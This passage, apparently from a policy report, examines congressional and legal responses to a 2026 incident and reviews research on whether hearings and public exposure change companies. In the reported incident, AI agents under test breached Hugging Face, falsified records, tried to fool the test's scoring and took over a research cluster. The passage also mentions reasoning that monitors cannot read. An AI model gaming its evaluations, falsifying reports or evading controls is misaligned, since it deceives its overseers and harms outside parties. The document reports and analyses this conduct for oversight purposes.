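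The chosen dates excluded the first unauthorised messages in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster after 13 July. The agreed questions were about what the agents had done and how they had reasoned about it. OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies were out of scope, as was whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

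OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the terms. METR said that, apart from cases it marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the marked cases concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which is closely related to why the breach happened.

METR disclosed two further weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Unlike a public accident investigator, METR also needs companies to invite it in, and it acknowledged that a wish not to discourage future invitations had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

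Even so, the investigation produced facts that embarrassed OpenAI. METR established how many agents took part and found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. It also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool it. The early explanation had been that they were trying to steal the test's answers from Hugging Face. OpenAI also gave the investigators more access than its original terms required. It had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back twice and gave them about four times as many transcripts.

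METR could therefore explain the agents' conduct much better than it could explain the company's. In an inquiry like the NTSB's into the door plug, investigators would begin by asking the team that noticed the problem in May whom they told. METR has argued for broader investigations, in which investigators would have the power to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

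### A hearing without OpenAI

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties. Five days is short notice, and Tony Hayward of BP had nine days' notice. But private meetings are a poor substitute for sworn testimony, and OpenAI sent a representative to the New York City Council's hearing the following week.

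The five witnesses on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) programme were all outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, presented its findings. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him describing the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat. According to the article, he said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas METR's written report gives tens of thousands. The article and the report give the same number of agents that joined the attack.

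Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, including while the company uses it internally. He also wanted companies to make sure people can still read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand.

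Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might already apply to the breach, but that criminal hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person directed the attack. He urged Congress to consider making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos warned that many small American utilities lack the staff to monitor their networks, and that AI was making attacks on them faster and easier.

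Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compared METR's position to that of an investigator at Jurassic Park who is allowed to examine one worker's death but not the other dinosaur escapes. METR's description of its scope supports the comparison. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) recommends much greater transparency and a cut in the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for this research, and suggested reducing the share to, for example, 10 percent. The breach is good evidence for the first recommendation, but the second rests more on his forecast that companies may soon automate AI research. He put the odds of that happening by the end of 2028 at about even.

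Senators disagreed about whether the United States could slow AI development without falling behind China. Republican Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did, and fellow Republican Rick Scott repeatedly stressed competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. His point about China's desire for control is reasonable, but a government can restrict what AI does at home and still develop it quickly. Nobody at the hearing offered evidence that would settle the disagreement.

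The argument about China is also less relevant to the breach than to AI policy in general. If agents escape during a test, a country can stop the test and still continue the research. Stopping does have drawbacks, since OpenAI said its own precautions had caused significant cost and delay.

Hawley's concern about liability put him at odds with much of his party. The day before his hearing, President Trump and Speaker Johnson met privately with AI executives, who signed a statement of safety values that Trump called "morally binding". House Democrats had asked Johnson in August to arrange public hearings.

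The senators heard competent witnesses but learned little about decisions inside OpenAI. Unlike DeFazio at the Boeing hearing, Hawley had neither the chief executive as a witness nor, as far as is publicly known, the company's records.

### Deadlines, subpoenas and a change of majority

By early December 2026, no reply from OpenAI to Hawley's questions had become public. The company may have answered privately, so it is unclear whether it met his 1 October deadline. There was also no public sign of a congressional subpoena over the breach.

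Congress had shown that it could compel OpenAI when a committee chair wanted to. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Altman about the company's dealings with foreign governments over online speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Republican leaders evidently thought that subject worth a subpoena, but they had not issued one over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

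State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, six days before the House Democrats did, saying that it might have broken state and federal law and asking it to preserve its records. Fifteen states joined the letter. Alabama also subpoenaed the company for the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. California's attorney general later issued a subpoena too (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026)). These demands may produce the internal emails that members of Congress have asked for, but prosecutors, unlike committees, often have no reason to publish what they find.

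Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over the committee chairs, along with subpoena power, in January 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Hawley will lose the chair of his subcommittee. Under the Senate's present rules, the Democrat who takes over the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations will be able to subpoena OpenAI without Republican consent. The new chairs can use the questions in Casar's and Blumenthal's letters, and the attorneys general have made it riskier for OpenAI to discard the documents that would answer them. But the new chairs are not obliged to continue either inquiry.

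### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI tells its critics that it investigated the breach thoroughly, published a detailed report, involved outsiders and supports mandatory rules. Much of this is true. It published its technical report five weeks after disclosing its involvement, and the security firm CrowdStrike advised on the investigation. OpenAI also volunteered some damaging facts, acknowledging that it had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to the test and that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

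The defence is weaker on completeness. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine and what to redact, and outsiders discovered the posts on the German website. Even generous voluntary disclosure can be selective, and readers cannot tell what is missing.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He wanted testing standards, independent assessments and rules for reporting incidents. This is closer to what Altman proposed in 2023 than to what Altman told Cruz in 2025. Because OpenAI has a record of resisting particular bills, its support for a bill with those provisions would be better evidence of its position than a statement of principle.

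### Did Congress cause the changes?

OpenAI promised several changes after the breach, and the dates already rule out Congress as the source of some of them.

| Change | When it became public | Formal requests from Congress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Altman says OpenAI has "paused training" | 28 July | None |
| OpenAI confirms a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold | 18 August | Briefing request and 23 questions |
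| Staff must pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | 26 August | Briefing request and 23 questions |
| Fully autonomous shutdown becomes an "end goal" | 26 August | Briefing request and 23 questions |

The 30-minute rule closely matches Hawley's complaint about continued testing, but OpenAI announced it two weeks before he wrote. The House Democrats' letter may have had some influence, since it had asked on 10 August what rules governed the escalation of incidents and when OpenAI could have halted this one. But any competent investigator, including OpenAI's own, would have asked the same questions.

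Automated shutdown is a weaker case because House Democrats had not specifically requested it, and OpenAI has described it as an aim without giving a completion date. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), alerts for now go to researchers and security engineers, who decide whether to stop the work.

OpenAI also had several other reasons to act. It had harmed another company, and the attorneys general had threatened legal action. It was also worried about its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had first paused some work after assessing how capable Astra might be at hacking. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI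 called the suit "completely without merit". The suit came too late to explain the August promises, but it may give the company a reason to keep them.

Each of the promised changes could have been prompted by something other than Congress. Legislators probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, but there is no good evidence that they changed its decisions.

It is too soon to know whether the changes will last. The new safeguards rely heavily on reading models' chains of thought, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after disclosing that it was "less monitorable", according to Blumenthal. If models' reasoning becomes harder to read, the alerts will become less reliable even if staff follow the 30-minute rule. In a year, a committee could ask OpenAI how many severe alerts there had been, how quickly staff responded and how often they stopped a run. OpenAI should have those figures,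 and they would be much harder to fake than a general assurance.

### Bills in Congress and the duty to report in California

The breach gave new momentum to federal legislation, but none of the proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. ABC News covered a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, Roll Call covered Hawley's proposals, and The Next Web covered the AI Kill Switch Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three more bills.

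| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules |
| Hawley's liability bill | Make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |
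| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Create a regulator that could block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Create a regulator and require its approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Create a regulator, put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm to others |

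The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force, but they don't fit the breach equally well. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so requiring approval before release would not by itself have stopped the test. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the agents' messages in May, but only if someone had shown them. The SAFE AI draft therefore fits the breach best, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it had only one Republican supporter.

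The government can use a power to shut down a model only if it knows something has gone wrong. In July, OpenAI itself did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until it was over. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that companies may never publicly report many such incidents.

California already requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. Large developers must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and they can submit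 these summaries confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

KQED concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. It read the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could dispute the exclusion, because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well agents could hack an assigned target, not whether they would evade the company's own controls. If KQED is right, a developer that had a similar breach could lawfully keep it from the state.

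European law is broader but may have the same gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order models off the market. OpenAI says it never put the model behind the intrusion on the market, and The Next Web reported that it was unsettled whether the reporting duty covered a model used only internally.

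## Statistical studies of hearings and public exposure

The dates ruled out Congress as the source of some of OpenAI's changes but could not show that it caused any others. More detail about BP, Boeing and OpenAI would not solve this problem, because each faced several kinds of pressure at once. Famous disasters are also a biased sample, because people tend to forget the hearings that led to nothing.

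Researchers have studied thousands of hearings or companies at once. They can describe fairly well what legislators and witnesses do during hearings, but they know much less about what companies do afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from studies of press releases about unsafe workplaces.

### Speeches disguised as questions

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park scored about a million statements that House members made in 12,820 committee hearings between 1997 and 2016. She counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. She treated statements that described or sought facts as the opposite. Online workers compared 3,000 short passages in pairs and chose the one closer to grandstanding. Park used their choices to train software that scored every statement, then converted the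 scores to a scale from 0 to 100. On passages not used in training, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' (1 would be perfect agreement).

Park found that the same member grandstands more when their party is in the minority. The member's grandstanding score is 0.6 points higher under divided government and 1.3 points higher when the majority party also holds the White House. Members' scores typically vary by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another, so both effects are modest. Park argues that members who have little power to pass laws make speeches instead. House Democrats were in this position when they questioned OpenAI in 2026, but the effect is too small to justify ignoring a question because a minority member asked it.

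Committee chairs differ more from their colleagues, with statements scoring about 4.4 points lower, although some of that gap may come from longer procedural remarks that Park's filters did not remove. From January 2027, Democratic chairs will face a Republican president. Park's estimates suggest that majority members grandstand more under divided government, but this result is not statistically significant.

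The scores are only relative, so they cannot measure how much hearing time members waste. They also leave out the Senate, where executives of AI companies have given most of their congressional testimony. And a question can both embarrass a witness and produce information, as when DeFazio confronted Muilenburg with Boeing's own 10-second test.

*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports that hearings about problems attract more grandstanding than hearings about solutions or their implementation. A hearing after a disaster is nearly always about a problem. Members may also benefit from grandstanding. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes Park's finding that when a member grandstands more than in the previous Congress, "their vote share tends to increase". Few voters watch hearings, but Park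 assumes that members repeat their best lines in newsletters and on social media.

### Which witnesses bring analysis

The choice of witness also matters, as members found when they spent hours questioning Hayward about a well he said he knew little about. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. Among witnesses whose affiliation they could identify, 25 percent were federal officials and 9 percent were from corporations.

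For House hearings from 1997 to 2016, they also measured how much analysis each witness offered by counting words such as "data", "estimate" and "cost". Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and representatives of religious groups used the lowest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of these words than private citizens did.

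This word count is a crude measure. When two research assistants rated 100 passages by their own judgment, their ratings correlated with it at only 0.6, according to the *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*. One of the highest-scoring statements was "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs", which contains no analysis. "Decision" is also on the list, so a chief executive could raise his score by repeatedly denying that he took part in a decision. The measure also undervalues witnesses like the parents who testified about chatbots, whose evidence was conversations that no expert could have supplied.

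A more useful finding for AI comes from Congress's 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, even though they had lost a source of advice. Committees seem to need some expertise of their own to know which outsiders to call.

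### When disasters lead to learning

A well-informed inquiry can still change nothing. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, describes five ways governments respond to disasters:

- They change policy abruptly without trying to learn from the event, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
- They publish an incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials. Birkland's example is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
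- They investigate and also change policy, but the changes have little to do with the findings.
- They investigate carefully and then do nothing, which has happened after some aviation accidents.
- They investigate carefully and act on the results. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, for example, NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely.

Birkland regards only the last of these as real learning and calls the reports from the first three "fantasy learning documents". The House inquiry into the 737 MAX comes close to the *Columbia* example, because the resulting law required manufacturers to disclose the kind of information Boeing had withheld. Congress's response to Deepwater Horizon looks more like the fourth pattern, although the Interior Department did write new rules.

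The publisher's summary of Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists several conditions that make policy change more likely, including press coverage, concern among a large part of the public, organised advocates and existing policy ideas. AI had most of these by late 2026. But existing ideas can also distort the response, because people use a disaster to promote what they already wanted. Some of the bills that gained attention after the Hugging Face breach would not have prevented it.

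Even a suitable law may not change what people do. In the same book, Birkland examines mitigation, which is work to reduce the damage from future earthquakes or floods. Congress wrote mitigation into several laws, and states had to produce mitigation plans to qualify for federal grants. The plans were often a formality with little connection to the projects the states then built. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main grant programme was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland concludes that officials' behaviour did not change. The FAA's expert panel found a similar gap at Boeing between the company's safety programmes and what its employees knew about them.

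Birkland did find one promising effort, Project Impact, which the federal emergency agency started in 1997 to encourage towns to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration ended it in 2001, partly, according to Birkland, because the agency's director had created the programme and Congress had never required it. The programmes that companies announce after a hearing are similarly vulnerable when a new chief executive arrives.

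Birkland illustrates his five patterns with examples but does not count how often each occurs. In a separate article, *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he acknowledges that it is difficult to test whether anyone has learned from a disaster. He studied governments, but a company can learn from an accident even if Congress does not.

### What happens to the share price

Researchers who study companies called before Congress have looked mainly at share prices. They use event studies, which compare a company's return around an event with the return investors would otherwise have expected. *A source of new information?*, a University of Texas thesis, examined 99 listed companies whose representatives testified at 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. It found that testifying lowered their share returns.

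Ridge, Ingram and colleagues (2019), in *Market reactions to non-market strategy*, found the opposite and argue that investors see an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence. The gains were larger when a chief executive testified and when the testimony was long. They were also larger when the company faced a high risk of regulation and the legislators were negative, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019).

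The two studies may disagree because they cover different hearings. A company explaining how a bill would affect its industry is in a much better position than one that has just spilled oil. Neither study isolates hearings after disasters, so neither gives a good prediction for a company in BP's situation.

Share prices are also a poor measure of safety. They can fall because investors expect a company to spend more on precautions, or because investors expect it to lose customers without changing anything. No study seems to measure safety practices inside companies before and after their executives testify. The closest statistical evidence on oversight itself is Feinstein's work, which covers government agencies rather than companies.

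### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best substitute is a study of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It did not announce the rule publicly. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

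Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the inspection and the fine, looking at what OSHA's inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation. Neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of those just below it. But crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because OSHA did not apply its rule consistently. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. That is a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.36 without one.

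In the published version, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Serious accidents also became less common. In the draft, workplaces had 47 percent fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalization of several workers if a nearby workplace had received a penalty above the cutoff. That estimate is less certain than the one for violations because such accidents are rare.

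Johnson also tested other explanations. The effect disappeared when he replaced the real cutoff with arbitrary amounts. With the real cutoff, it also held for inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which matters because publicity might change who complains to the agency. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve.

Johnson's evidence is weaker for the companies that OSHA named. Their later violations seemed to fall, but the sample was small and Johnson called the result only suggestive. In an earlier draft (Johnson 2014), most of these estimates were not statistically significant.

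### From a press release to a hearing

Johnson shows that companies respond when another company in the same business is publicly exposed, even if they have had no accident themselves. This makes it more plausible that a hearing can change companies other than its main target, as the June 2010 hearing on oil-spill plans may have done with BP's competitors. But hearings differ in several ways from the kind of exposure Johnson studied, which limits how far his estimate applies to them.

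OSHA's press releases described specific violations of existing rules, such as a missing guardrail, so a manager who read one could immediately check his own factory for the same problem. The House committee's letter to BP about five decisions was nearly as specific. A senator's question about whether AI might escape human control gives another company much less to act on.

A manager also had reason to think OSHA might inspect his own factory next, since it inspected workplaces every day and kept issuing press releases. Congress, by contrast, seldom questions a company unless something has already gone wrong, as the fire-alarm theory predicts, so a company that has avoided a public disaster may reasonably expect to avoid a hearing.

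The effect also depended on union strength. In counties where unions were relatively strong, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at each neighbouring workplace inspected, but Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak. He concluded that employers acted partly because they feared what their workers would do with the information. AI researchers seldom belong to unions, but they are hard to replace and can resign, as Coxon did. It is unknown whether that gives them similar power over safety.

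In a later presentation, *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2022) reported larger effects in places with robust local newspapers. A hearing with a famous chief executive has an advantage here because it gets far more coverage than an OSHA press release. But the coverage may focus on the argument between the senator and the witness, from which other companies learn nothing about what to fix.

OSHA's inspectors could go back and count violations, but nobody regularly inspects AI companies against a common set of safety rules. This is the hardest difference to overcome, because if a hearing about OpenAI made Google more careful, no similar count would show it.

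### Voluntary and compelled recalls

Car recalls offer evidence on whether companies learn more when they address problems voluntarily or when they are forced to. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. They measured learning by how many involuntary recalls a company had later. Voluntary recalls reduced that number more than involuntary ones did. They argue that this is at least partly because companies examine a problem less deeply when someone else orders the recall. The effect differed between specialists and companies with a broad range of cars.

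Other explanations are possible. A well-run company may both recall cars early and build better ones. Voluntary recalls also leave the regulator fewer faults to order recalls for, which would reduce later involuntary recalls even if the company had learned nothing.

The result can be reconciled with Johnson's, even though a press release is a form of outside pressure and it worked, because OSHA did not order the neighbouring workplaces to do anything. Their managers saw what had happened to someone else and chose to act, much as a carmaker does when it recalls a car before the regulator requires it. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for serious faults but had no effect on involuntary ones, which supports this reading.

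A hearing falls somewhere between a voluntary and a compulsory recall. The company is legally free to decide what to do afterwards, but its lawyers may choose the smallest change that will satisfy the committee. Haunschild and Rhee's result is a reason to examine how a company arrived at a reform, as well as whether it adopted one. Boeing's practice of merely counting who had finished safety training looks like the shallow learning they describe.

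### A study that could settle the question

Ruling out other causes is the hardest of the four checks on whether an inquiry caused a change, and Johnson's method does this. A similar study of hearings would compare companies that Congress questioned with companies it nearly questioned. The two groups would need to have had similar accidents, and which companies testified would need to depend on chance, for example because a committee voted 12 to 11 against a subpoena, or because a government shutdown cancelled a hearing that nobody rescheduled.

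The study would also need a measure of safety before and after the hearing, collected by someone other than the company. OSHA's planned inspections might work for companies in many industries, but they would miss hazards such as a badly designed aircraft or a weak well. For AI companies, the measure could be the figures on severe alerts that a committee might request from OpenAI. Outside inspectors would have to start recording those figures now, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them after a disaster.

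Researchers would also need a third group of companies, from an industry that the committee had not investigated. If hearings work as press releases do, companies that were not questioned will also improve, because they watched a competitor being questioned. A comparison of questioned and unquestioned companies in the same industry might then show no difference, even though the hearing had made both groups safer.
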